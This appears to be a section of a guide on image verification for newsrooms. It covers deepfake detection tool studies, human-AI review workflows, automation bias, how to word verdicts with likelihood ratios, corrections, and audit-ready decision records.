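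When readers disagree, a third person can cast an independent vote or adjudicate after reading both sets of reasons. Voting works well when everybody answers from the same picture, but verification often depends on one reader finding something the others missed. If one editor finds the old post about the bus and two don't, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. An adjudicator should therefore see the evidence, and the desk should keep the original verdicts so it can measure disagreement later.

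### One investigator and six public tools

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested six free deepfake detection tools that investigators and journalists can use. Their preprint for the digital forensics conference DFRWS APAC 2026, *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, gives the full figures.

Three of the tools, Forensically, FotoForensics and InVID & WeVerify, display maps of compression, noise or copied regions for a person to interpret. The other three, FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI, are classifiers that return a verdict and a percentage. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience ran the tests.

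They tested the first group on 100 images, 63 of them fake. An investigator turned each tool's maps into a verdict, so those results are for a person working with a tool. They tested the classifiers on another 150 images, 90 of them fake. Before anyone ran the classifiers, one investigator judged all 150 images without knowing which were fake, using no aid except zooming in. The investigator did this in one session of an hour and 48 minutes, averaging 43 seconds per image.

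| | Images | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Genuine images accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forensically, with investigator | 100 | 78% | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics, with investigator | 100 | 74% | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify, with investigator | 100 | 69% | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive | 150 | 79% | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind | 150 | 68% | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | 150 | 66% | 48% | 93% |
| Investigator alone | 150 | 94% | 94% | 93% |

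The map-based tools led to many false alarms. In one genuine photograph, several InVID & WeVerify maps highlighted a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background, and the investigator wrongly called the picture fake. The classifiers missed many fakes, and their results varied greatly by generator. DecopyAI caught all ten faces from StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial avatar service.

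The investigator agreed with three classifiers, DecopyAI on 64% of the images (kappa 0.33), Bitmind on 66% (0.36) and FaceOnLive on 77% (0.54). When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right 83–89% of the time, mostly because the classifier had missed a fake. The investigator most often pointed to eyes, mouths and badly drawn objects, such as weapons with missing parts.

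The classifiers' percentages were little help in spotting these misses. On average, DecopyAI gave the fakes it missed a 3.9% probability of being fake, and FaceOnLive gave them 7.3%. Bitmind gave its missed fakes 24.3%, almost the same as the 24.0% it gave genuine images it classified correctly. DecopyAI was also more confident when it wrongly flagged a genuine image (94.0%) than when it correctly flagged a fake (88.3%). Rettinger and colleagues say the other two classifiers showed the same pattern more weakly, but their figures show the opposite. Each classifier wrongly flagged only four or five images, so these false-alarm averages are weak evidence.

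The investigator's 94% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89–97%, but this accounts only for chance in which images were in the test. One investigator's result can't show how much investigators differ, how often two would agree, or how well a typical one would do. Investigators could differ widely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing, while the adults in their 20s in Kim and colleagues' portrait test got 88.5% right.

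The images themselves may also have made the fakes easier to spot. Of the 90 fakes, 54 were no more than 500 pixels on their longest side, compared with 12 of the 60 genuine images, so an investigator could have used size as a clue. All the genuine crime scenes were frames from surveillance video, which may look very different from generated scenes. Many of the generators are several years old. The first image set contains 10 tampered photographs according to one passage and 19 according to a table, but only 10 fits the total.

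The preprint calls experienced investigators "the most reliable single resource" for detecting deepfakes. The data support only the narrower claim in the conference abstract from Rettinger and colleagues, that this investigator scored higher than every classifier on these images. The abstract recommends escalating cases where the person and the classifier disagree.

### Whether a person and a machine together beat either alone

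That recommendation assumes that people and machines make different mistakes, which seems partly true of the investigator and FaceOnLive. The investigator got nine of the 150 images wrong, and FaceOnLive got six of those nine right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have made only three mistakes. But FaceOnLive was wrong in 29 of the 35 disagreements, so always deferring to it would have lowered the investigator's accuracy from 94% to 79%.

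The best-known evidence for combining human judgment with a detector is an experiment by Groh and colleagues (2022), who showed people videos, asked for a judgment, then revealed a detector's probability and let them revise their answer. According to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people alone got 66% right, the detector got 65%, and people who had seen its output got 73%. However, the detector and the people were about equally good on their own, and *Is this real?* points out that the test used only videos, some of them of familiar politicians.

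The result doesn't hold in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on many kinds of task. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when that was the people, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

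In one of those experiments, people working alone scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. In the same experiment, people alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar loss in lie detection. People who saw predictions from a 90%-accurate model got only 76% right, because they overruled it too often. The same could happen with clean AI portraits, which the best model judges better than people do. For an edited storefront or a false caption, the reviewer can find evidence that isn't available to the detector, so combining the two is much more likely to help. This is an inference from the pattern of results,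 since neither Groh and colleagues nor Rettinger and colleagues let people search for sources.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can mistakenly overrule the machine when it is right, or follow it when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

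Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested this reliance using real and synthetic faces. Each of the 295 participants judged 80 faces, each shown beside a note with a prediction. Half the predictions were wrong. Some participants believed the notes came from an AI, and others believed they came from people.

Participants agreed with 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the predictions selectively. The 43% overstates automation bias, because some participants would have made those mistakes anyway. In the earlier study that supplied the faces, people misjudged the selected ones about 28% of the time, so the wrong predictions probably added around 15 percentage points to the error rate. The source of the predictions made no significant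 difference, so a wrong prediction from a colleague may be as harmful as one from a machine.

Among participants with AI notes, those who viewed AI more favourably were worse at telling the faces apart. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking AI suggestions and found that attitudes to AI predicted success better than age or other demographic factors did.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so the figures don't carry over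 to a clinic or a news desk, but they suggest that expertise alone doesn't protect a reviewer from being misled by wrong suggestions.

### Showing the score first, last or never

If a score can lead reviewers to make a mistake, the desk could show it later. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person and gave them advice from a model that was right 92.5% of the time.

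Letting people request the advice made no difference to overall accuracy. They asked for it in about a quarter of cases, presumably when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it. In another experiment, 86 people worked without advice, with advice from the start, and with advice only if their first decision contradicted the model. Both kinds of advice beat none. The errors in the two conditions with advice break down as follows:

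| Share of all decisions | Advice from the start | Advice only after a contradiction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the model's mistake independently, so saw no advice | n/a | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Deciding before seeing the model's advice more than halved the cases in which people followed wrong advice, but it also meant that nothing prompted a second look when a person and the model made the same mistake. The difference in total errors was not statistically significant.

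A third option is never to show the score. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a rule in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

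h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

If all three are right 80% of the time, this gives 89.6%. Shared errors reduce the gain.

Berger and colleagues simulated the rule on ten existing sets of human judgments, including judgments of Groh and colleagues' videos, by pairing people who had worked without advice. In all ten sets, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker agreed with the correct AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who had seen the advice. The rule was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

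At the news desk, only about a quarter of the pictures the detector flags are fake, so this rule adds a lot of work. A flag counts as a vote for "fake", so every flagged picture that the first reviewer considers genuine needs a tiebreaker. If reviewers miss 10% of fakes and reject 5% of genuine pictures, about 482 of the 650 flagged pictures would go to a second reviewer, adding 48 hours of work a day. If the two reviewers err independently, the desk would stop about 14 more fakes and wrongly reject about 23 more genuine pictures. Under the earlier cost rule, the extra work is worthwhile if a wrongly rejected picture costs 5 units, but not if it costs 100.

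The desk could therefore show the score last for ordinary pictures and reserve independent second readers for accusations and other serious cases. The best reviewers should read second. In Berger and colleagues' data, a weak first reader with a strong tiebreaker was 17 points more accurate than the same reader with AI advice, but a weak tiebreaker eliminated the advantage.

### Rare fakes and test images

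People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After a long run of empty images, people search more briefly and need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

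Some of these misses happen when people give the wrong answer by accident. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Later experiments with more difficult, luggage-like images still found many misses, so an undo button is worth having but won't solve the problem.

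The rarity of fakes matters most in the desk's random sample of cleared pictures, where only one in 234 is fake. A reviewer who saw only that sample would probably start to skim, and the desk would then underestimate how many fakes its software misses. Mixing the sample into the main queue, where 17% of the pictures are fake, should help.

Airport security handles the problem with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test, whether they reported it or missed it. Managers get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see targets more often than they would from real threats alone.

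A news desk could insert known fakes into its queue in the same way and remove them before publication. If 5% of the roughly 50 pictures a reviewer checks each day were tests, she would see 100 test images in about 40 working days. If she caught 90, her true detection rate on such images would probably lie between 83% and 94%.

The measurement probably transfers to image review better than the boost to attention does. An X-ray screener judges what is on the screen, while an image reviewer also searches the web and contacts the sender. A search for a well-known fake will turn up its fact-check, and a new fake has no photographer for the reviewer to contact. Test images therefore mostly measure the visual part of the review, and only for the kinds of fake the desk already knows about. Too many tests could make reviewers suspicious of genuine pictures, so the desk should also insert known genuine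 pictures and count false alarms.

### Fatigue, violent images and deadlines

Long shifts seem to reduce accuracy somewhat. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 40 radiologists and trainees on X-rays of possible fractures before and after a day's work. Their score for separating fractures from normal bones fell from 0.885 to 0.852, where 0.5 is guessing. The study didn't measure how quickly people tire of checking news pictures, so it would be sensible for a desk to track its own reviewers' results on test images by hour of the shift.

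Violent pictures can harm the people who review them. Feinstein, Audet and Waknine (2014), in *Witnessing images of extreme violence*, surveyed 116 journalists who handled material from the public. Those who viewed violent images more often reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and depression. A survey can't prove that the images caused the symptoms, but the risk is serious enough to act on. Software can show a picture in grey or blur it until the reviewer opens it. Both methods may hide details the reviewer needs, so they work better for searching and sorting than for close inspection. Matching known images spares people from reviewing the same violent picture each time somebody uploads it. Reviewers should be able to decline a picture without giving a reason.

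Time pressure makes it tempting to accept the machine's answer, as Berger and colleagues warn. The investigator in Rettinger and colleagues' test needed only 43 seconds to look for visible flaws, but tracing a source takes longer, so a rushed reviewer is likely to skip it. Without that search, the bus looks like a genuine photograph from that morning. If time runs out before the search is finished, the reviewer should note that in the record.

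### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. A human reviewer agreed with the software. Google closed the account and reported the father, and the police opened an investigation. Kashmir Hill described the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022, in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal.*

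Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. Medical experts had trained the reviewers to look for such signs but didn't advise on individual cases. Google also cited a video, found in the account after the first flag, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

We can't tell from this whether the first reviewer would have reached the same conclusion without the software's flag. The photographs were genuine, and the mistake was about why someone had taken them. Inspecting the pixels more carefully could not have settled that, but the nurse's request could have. The father explained his son's infection in his appeal, but Google still refused to restore the account. A police investigator who obtained the father's messages and search history as well as the pictures concluded that no crime had occurred.

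## Writing a verdict that states its confidence and limits

The picture of the burning bus is a genuine photograph with a false caption, and a one-word verdict can't describe both. If the editor labels it "real", readers will think that a bus burned in their city that morning, but if she labels it "fake", they may conclude that somebody invented the fire.

Princeton CITP advises newsrooms not to treat their tools as definitive classifiers of "real" and "fake". Other pairs of labels can mislead too. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) proposes "authentic" and "plausibly deniable". Software tries to reproduce a picture with an image generator, computes an index from the result, and labels the picture authentic if the index reaches a calibrated threshold. Every other picture is labelled plausibly deniable, including some genuine photographs that a generator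 can easily reproduce. These labels express doubt more clearly, but neither indicates whether the caption is accurate, and a politician could use the "plausibly deniable" label to dismiss a damaging but genuine photograph.

### Separate findings on generation, alteration and the claim

A more useful verdict gives separate findings on whether AI generated the picture, whether somebody deceptively altered it, and whether the accompanying claim is true. The editor quotes the claim and, if necessary, splits it into what happened, where and when. She records separately what the desk will do with the picture.

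Evidence often settles only one of these findings. In Amped Software's *Deepfake Forensics Workflow for Image Analysis*, an analyst examining a view of London finds a small area whose compression doesn't match its surroundings. The method can show that something is wrong there, but not how somebody changed it. The finding should therefore be "altered, method unknown", not "AI-generated".

Evidence about the claim can be just as incomplete. In *How To Do Context Analysis of Digital Images in Amped Authenticate*, Fontani examines a daylight photograph whose recorded time, 18:56, is after sunset at that location. The file's GPS clock gives 16:56 local time, which fits the light. Either the camera's clock was wrong or somebody changed the metadata. A staged scene is even harder to assess, because the camera accurately records what somebody arranged in front of it.

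Each finding needs its own confidence level. A workable but apparently untested rule is to reserve "high" for findings that rest on at least two independent kinds of evidence, with no serious conflict. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes a similar rule in Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source for crucial facts. "Moderate" could mean one strong piece of evidence, and "low" could mean that the evidence only leans one way.

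"Inconclusive" is a proper result when the checks don't settle a question. The editor should say what evidence is missing and why the question remains open, for example because the file is too small or the sources conflict. If nobody looked into the question, the right entry is "not examined".

### Why "no sign of generation found" doesn't mean "authentic"

*Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, while "None of the material was present" may not be one.

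*Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), a guide for forensic laboratories from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), applies the same reasoning to images. An examiner can't prove that nobody manipulated an image, but a thorough examination may show that manipulation is unlikely. SWGDE also warns that a skilled person can alter a single still image without leaving detectable traces, and recommends examining several images of the same subject where possible. SWGDE's *Current Documents* still listed version 2.0 of the guide in August 2026.

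When the detector clears a picture, most of the desk's confidence in it comes from the rarity of fakes. The detector clears 95% of genuine pictures and 20% of fakes, so a clear result is 4.75 times as common among genuine pictures as among fakes. On an ordinary day, when 2% of incoming pictures are fake, a clear result lowers the chance of a fake to 0.4%. If half were fake, it would lower the chance only to 17%.

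The verdict "consistent with a genuine photograph" does not rule out a good fake, which would also fit that description. The Regulator lists "consistent with" among the phrases to avoid when an expert has only one side's account to consider, because the findings may fit other explanations just as well.

### Probability, likelihood ratio or words

An editor usually wants a probability, such as the 24.6% chance that a flagged picture is fake. That figure depends on the desk's base rate of fakes, so it doesn't apply to anyone else's pictures.

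A likelihood ratio compares how probable the findings are under each of two competing explanations, and it leaves out the base rate. For a flag from the desk's detector, the ratio is 16. The 2015 guideline for evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends this form for all forensic disciplines. Under the guideline, an examiner assesses the two probabilities but doesn't say which explanation is true. ENFSI published a separate manual on image authentication in 2021.

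The two explanations need careful wording, because the ratio compares only those two. Strong evidence for "unaltered photograph" over "entirely AI-generated" doesn't rule out a photograph with two parked vehicles edited out.

Readers can easily misread "The flag is 16 times as probable if the picture is fake" to mean that the picture is 16 times as likely to be fake as genuine, which would be a 94% chance. This mistake is called the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. At the desk, the chance that a flagged picture is fake is actually 24.6%, and at an insurer where 0.5% of pictures were fake, it would be 7.4%.

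#### Who supplies the prior probability

Whoever makes the decision should supply the prior probability, the chance that the image is fake before considering the test result. In court, the decision-maker is the judge or jury, who hear evidence that the examiner may not have. A news desk makes its own decisions, so it can use the base rate from its random sample. An outside laboratory should give the desk a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the desk.

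The decision-maker also supplies the costs. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) makes this division for fake audio, and it works equally well for pictures. Suppose the desk has no reviewer free and must either clear or reject a flagged picture. If missing a fake costs 100 units and rejecting a genuine picture costs 5, the desk should reject whenever the likelihood ratio is above 2.45. If both mistakes cost 100, the ratio must be above 49. The detector's ratio of 16 justifies rejection in the first case but not the second.

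#### What the words mean

A verbal scale assigns a phrase to each range of likelihood ratios. ENFSI gives its scale only as an illustration, and the Regulator's differs from it:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for one explanation over the other | ENFSI: alternative wording | Regulator's wording |
|---:|---|---|---|
| About 3–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | Moderate | More probable | More probable |
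| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Much more probable | Very much more probable |

ENFSI's lowest band starts at 2, and its scale continues past a million. "Much more probable" means ten times as much evidence on one scale as on the other, so a verdict has to name the scale it uses and preferably show all of it.

People can misread the words even with the scale in front of them. ENFSI warns that readers may take "weak support" for one explanation as support for the other. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) found this effect in *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*. They gave about 900 people a summary of a theft trial with expert evidence of varying strength. People who read evidence weakly supporting guilt tended to become less convinced of guilt, especially when the expert used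 words instead of numbers. In both formats, people changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule would require.

*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how readers in 24 countries understood phrases such as "very likely" from UN climate reports. Readers thought the phrases meant probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase reduced this error. Neither experiment used verdicts on images, but the desk could reasonably expect similar misunderstandings.

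Sometimes the desk has no numbers to print. SWGDE advises against numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation. ENFSI allows examiners to base a likelihood ratio on documented experience but still wants them to indicate its rough size. The Regulator is stricter. An expert whose opinion rests only on experience must say so and use words alone, and nobody should convert those words back into a ratio. The stricter rule seems safer for an editor's image search, because the desk hasn't measured how often such searches lead to the wrong conclusion.

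The desk could therefore use probabilities in its routing rule, where it knows the base rate, and give likelihood ratios to partners who have their own base rates. With good data, the Regulator's rounding rule gives likelihood ratios of 16 for a flag and 5 for a clear result. Public verdicts can state "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, define these terms beside the verdict, and give the reasons in plain language. If the desk publishes a probability, it should include the base rate it used.

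### The statement of limits

A general warning that "no tool is perfect" doesn't help anyone judge a particular verdict. The statement of limits should include:

- The version of the file. The desk gives its hash and dimensions, and says whether it is the camera original. As SWGDE points out, a hash can show that two files are identical but not that the scene is true.
- The checks that the desk ran and those it didn't. A reader might otherwise assume that somebody had contacted the photographer.
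- Measured error rates, with the number and kind of images in the test. If the desk has no measured rate for a check, it says so.
- Conditions outside those tests, such as screenshots or new generators. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) sets a threshold on 5,000 authentic images to allow 5% false alarms. That rate applies to future photographs only if they are exchangeable with the 5,000.
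- The evidence that would change the verdict. ENFSI requires a caveat that new information may lead to a review, but naming the missing evidence is more useful because somebody may have it.

### The same verdict written badly and well

A poor verdict on the bus might look like this:

> VERIFIED: REAL. Our AI is 99.6% certain that this photo is authentic. There is no manipulation. The image is consistent with a bus fire in the city this morning.

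The 99.6% figure is arithmetically correct, since 0.4% of the pictures that the detector clears are fake. But it is an average for all cleared pictures and counts photographs with false captions as genuine. The detector cannot establish that "there is no manipulation". The last sentence would fit a photograph of almost any bus fire, and it leads readers to believe the false caption.

For the better version, suppose the three-year-old post also contains two other frames of the fire, and that a local newspaper reported the fire at the time. The test figures are invented too.

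> **Verdict 1.** The claim "A bus on fire in the city this morning" is false, with high confidence. The photograph shows a bus fire in another country three years ago. The same picture appears in a three-year-old post, and the road signs match the country named there. We found no sign that the picture was generated. We have high confidence that a camera took it, because the old post has two more frames from different positions and a local newspaper reported the fire. The detector's low score is weak evidence, since such scores are about 5 times as common among genuine pictures as among fakes. We also found no sign of alteration, but with moderate confidence, because an edit made before the first post could appear in both the reader's file and the older copy it matches. The reader's file is a 1,280 × 960 JPEG, not the camera original, and its full hash is in the decision record. We ran known-image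 matching, the detector and a reverse image search, and checked provenance data, watermark, metadata and compression. We did not use a multimodal model or analyze shadows and reflections. One editor reviewed the picture. In our last test, the detector caught 80% of 500 fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of 5,000 genuine pictures, all from our own intake. The test included few pictures of smoke or fire and none from generators released in the past two months. We have not measured how often our image searches mislead us. We still don't know who took the photograph, and the account that posted it has not replied to our message. This verdict would change if we found the camera original, a copy older than the post, or evidence that the newspaper described a different fire.

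Most readers need only the opening two sentences, so the desk can put the rest behind a link. The editor doesn't combine the findings into one score, because high confidence that the claim is false would offset high confidence that the photograph is genuine. SWGDE would also require a second, comparably trained person to review the result independently. A news desk can't do that for every picture, but it can state in each verdict how many people reviewed the picture.

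### Corrections

Suppose the photographer replies three weeks later with the camera original, which shows a second vehicle that somebody removed before posting the picture. The desk should issue verdict 2 rather than edit verdict 1. Verdict 2 changes the finding on alteration to "altered, high confidence" and leaves the other two findings as they were. It links to verdict 1 and records what changed, when and on what evidence. Verdict 1 stays visible, with a notice at the top that verdict 2 supersedes it.

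If the desk overwrote the old verdict, people who had quoted it would seem to have misquoted the desk, and nobody could tell what an editor knew when she decided. The desk should also distinguish new evidence from its own mistakes. Here it had no access to the original, but if an editor had received the original on the first day and overlooked it, the desk should say so in verdict 2.

If the same picture arrives with a new caption, the desk needs a new finding on the claim, not a correction.

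A correction also has to reach the people and systems that relied on the old verdict. The desk should notify partners who received verdict 1 and replace the findings in its database of known images. Otherwise the software will match the next copy of the bus image to verdict 1 and report no sign of alteration.

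## What the decision record contains and what can be replayed

When the photographer's original of the burning bus arrives, three weeks after verdict 1, the desk has to find out whether its editor overlooked evidence or never had it. If the software saved the file's hash, the settings and the editor's answers at the time, the desk can settle this from the decision record, which it couldn't do from the published verdict.

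### A record for the burning bus

This shortened record contains two of the six checks the desk ran. All the values are invented, and a real record would contain full hashes.

```json
{
  "record_id": "2026-10-07-004182",
  "file": {
    "sha256": "7c1e…a904",
    "perceptual_hash": "dhash64-v2:3a5c96e1d0874b2f",
    "source": "reader upload, sender 5518",
    "received": "2026-10-07T09:42:16Z"
  },
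  "claim": "A bus on fire in the city this morning",
  "intended_use": "lead picture",
  "checks": [
    {
      "name": "detector",
      "model": "desk-detector 4.2, sha256 51bd…07ce",
      "preprocessing": "decoder 3.1; one bicubic resize to 512 px",
      "input_pixels_sha256": "e80a…11f3",
      "raw_logit": -1.2,
      "calibrator": {"version": "2026-09", "slope": 1.5, "offset": 0.2},
      "base_rate": 0.02,
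      "p_fake": 0.0041
    },
    {
      "name": "reverse image search",
      "run_at": "2026-10-07T10:05:40Z",
      "result": "same picture in a three-year-old post",
      "saved_page_sha256": "b36f…920d"
    }
  ],
  "routing": {
    "policy": "version 12, sha256 0d94…c6b8",
    "clear_limit": 0.01,
    "route": "REVIEW",
    "reason": "consequence"
  },
  "review": {
    "reviewer": "R-07",
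    "first_look":   {"fake": 0.05, "caption_false": 0.30},
    "before_score": {"fake": 0.02, "caption_false": 0.97},
    "after_score":  {"fake": 0.02, "caption_false": 0.97},
    "reasons": "Older post has two more frames; road signs match."
  },
  "verdict": {
    "generated": "no sign found; camera photograph, high confidence",
    "altered": "no sign found, moderate confidence",
    "claim": "false, high confidence"
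  },
  "limits": ["not the camera original", "photographer unknown",
             "multimodal model not run"]
}
```

An auditor can check the probability with a calculator. The calibrator, fitted on equal numbers of fake and genuine pictures, multiplies the logit by 1.5 and adds 0.2, which gives −1.6. The likelihood ratio is therefore e^−1.6, or 0.202. Multiplying it by prior odds of 1 to 49 gives odds of 0.0041, or a probability of about 0.41%. That is under the clearing limit of 1%, so the picture went to a person only because of its intended use.

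| Field | Why the desk keeps it | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original bytes | Ties the record to one file | Did the editor examine this file or another copy? |
| Source and time of receipt | Gives a contact and a latest possible date for the picture | Who might have a better copy, and did this one arrive before the supposed original? |
| Claim and intended use | Fixes what the editor had to judge | Was this caption false, or a later one? |
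| Model and preprocessing versions | Let somebody run the check again | Did the picture change, or the software? |
| Raw score | Allows recalibration later | Would a better calibrator have changed the route? |
| Calibrated probability, with calibrator and base rate | Shows what number the routing rule used | Was the error in the detector or in the conversion? |
| Thresholds and policy version | Preserve that day's rules | Did the software follow the rules then in force? |
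| Routing reason | Separates random samples from suspicious pictures | Can the auditor use this case to estimate missed fakes? |
| Reviewer identifier | Links decisions by the same person | Did two different people really review an accusation? |
| Judgments before and after the score | Show whether the score changed her mind | Did she follow the machine? |
| Reasons | Connect the evidence to the conclusion | What should a second reviewer check first? |
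| Verdict and limits | Preserve the wording and the gaps | What did the desk claim to know? |

The record contains three sets of judgments, which the reviewer made after her first look, after her search, and after seeing the detector's score. She went from 30% to 97% sure that the caption was false after finding the old post. If the software saved only her first and last answers, an auditor might attribute that change to the detector.

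For a picture that the software might decide alone, the record also needs the review cost k at that moment and the random number that determines whether the picture joins the 1% sample. Without them, nobody can replay the routing. The software should also list skipped checks as "not run".

### Exact and perceptual hashes

The record has two hashes of the picture, which serve different purposes. One is an exact hash, SHA-256. Nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is excellent evidence that the auditor has the file that the desk examined. The desk also has to archive the file, because a hash can't restore it if it is lost.

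The perceptual hash is the fingerprint used in known-image matching. It helps the desk find other copies of the picture, for example when verdict 2 replaces verdict 1. One simple kind, the difference hash, works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high.
2. Compare each pixel with its right-hand neighbour.
3. Write 1 if the left pixel is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits.

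If the bits were independent coin tosses, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ at 32 of the 64 positions on average, and would differ at 10 or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. Comparing 10,000 new pictures a day with a million old ones takes 10 billion comparisons, so the desk would get about 100 false matches a day. Real pictures would probably give more, because many have a bright sky above dark ground. A stricter limit reduces the false matches but misses more cropped or edited copies.

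### Putting the record in one canonical form

The desk also hashes the record itself to make later changes detectable. JSON complicates this because a program can write the same data in several ways, such as `{"p": 0.50, "route": "REVIEW"}` and `{"route":"REVIEW","p":0.5}`, which have different hashes. If a database reorders the fields, the record will look altered even though its data hasn't changed.

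*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, solves this by defining one canonical form. The software removes whitespace between elements, sorts field names at every level, keeps lists in their original order, writes numbers as JavaScript would, and encodes the result as UTF-8. The desk can still store the record in a readable layout and produce the canonical version only for hashing.

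Some values need care before they go into the record:

- JSON numbers in this scheme have the precision of a 64-bit floating-point number, which can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion. Post IDs on X are longer than that, so rounding could turn one post's ID into another's. The desk should store them as text.
- A crashed detector may return "not a number", which makes the canonicalising software stop with an error. The record should contain an error code instead.
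- The "é" in "Orléans" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The scheme leaves both as they are, so they give different hashes even though they look identical.

### What ISO/IEC 24970 requires

The standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a general standard for logs of AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. In the version put to a vote in late 2025 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Three kinds of event trigger logging: normal operation, including errors and unusual inputs; automated monitoring, for example for drift; and human oversight.

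VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, summarises what the log must hold. Most of it concerns failures: the error code and message, its severity and impact, what the system was doing, any retries or fallbacks, whether the system notified the user, and how it recovered. The log also needs timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

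The bus record has no field for any of those failures. If the image search had timed out twice before succeeding, the desk would need a separate log entry for each attempt, linked by the record's ID. ISO/IEC requires such links between events where managing risk calls for them and the technology allows them. The technical documentation must also explain which events the operator logs and why, how accurate the timestamps are, and what happens when the log runs out of space. Because the standard is general, a picture desk has to decide for itself whether to save a reviewer's answers before and after she sees a score.

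Some newsroom software already keeps records of this general kind. In 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, launched Made by Humans with the software company Flip-Pay. Its makers say the tool checks text, images, video and audio inside a publisher's editing system and records each review and interaction for auditing, but their description doesn't list the recorded fields. The tool automatically warns editors when they are about to publish something suspicious, so the publisher would have to save an editor's independent judgment before the warning appears.

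### Why the same picture can get a different score

Replay can go wrong before the detector starts, when the image is decoded. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard doesn't require all decoders to produce identical pixels. Beneš, Hofer and Böhme found in *Know Your Library* that even different versions of libjpeg, which many image programs use, give different outputs for the same input.

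Resizing is another source of variation, and "resized to 512 pixels" does not fully describe the preprocessing. *SysNoise* (2023) notes that two software packages can implement the same named resizing method differently. Shocher (2026) shows in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* that halving a picture twice with ordinary methods generally doesn't give the same pixels as reducing it to a quarter in one step.

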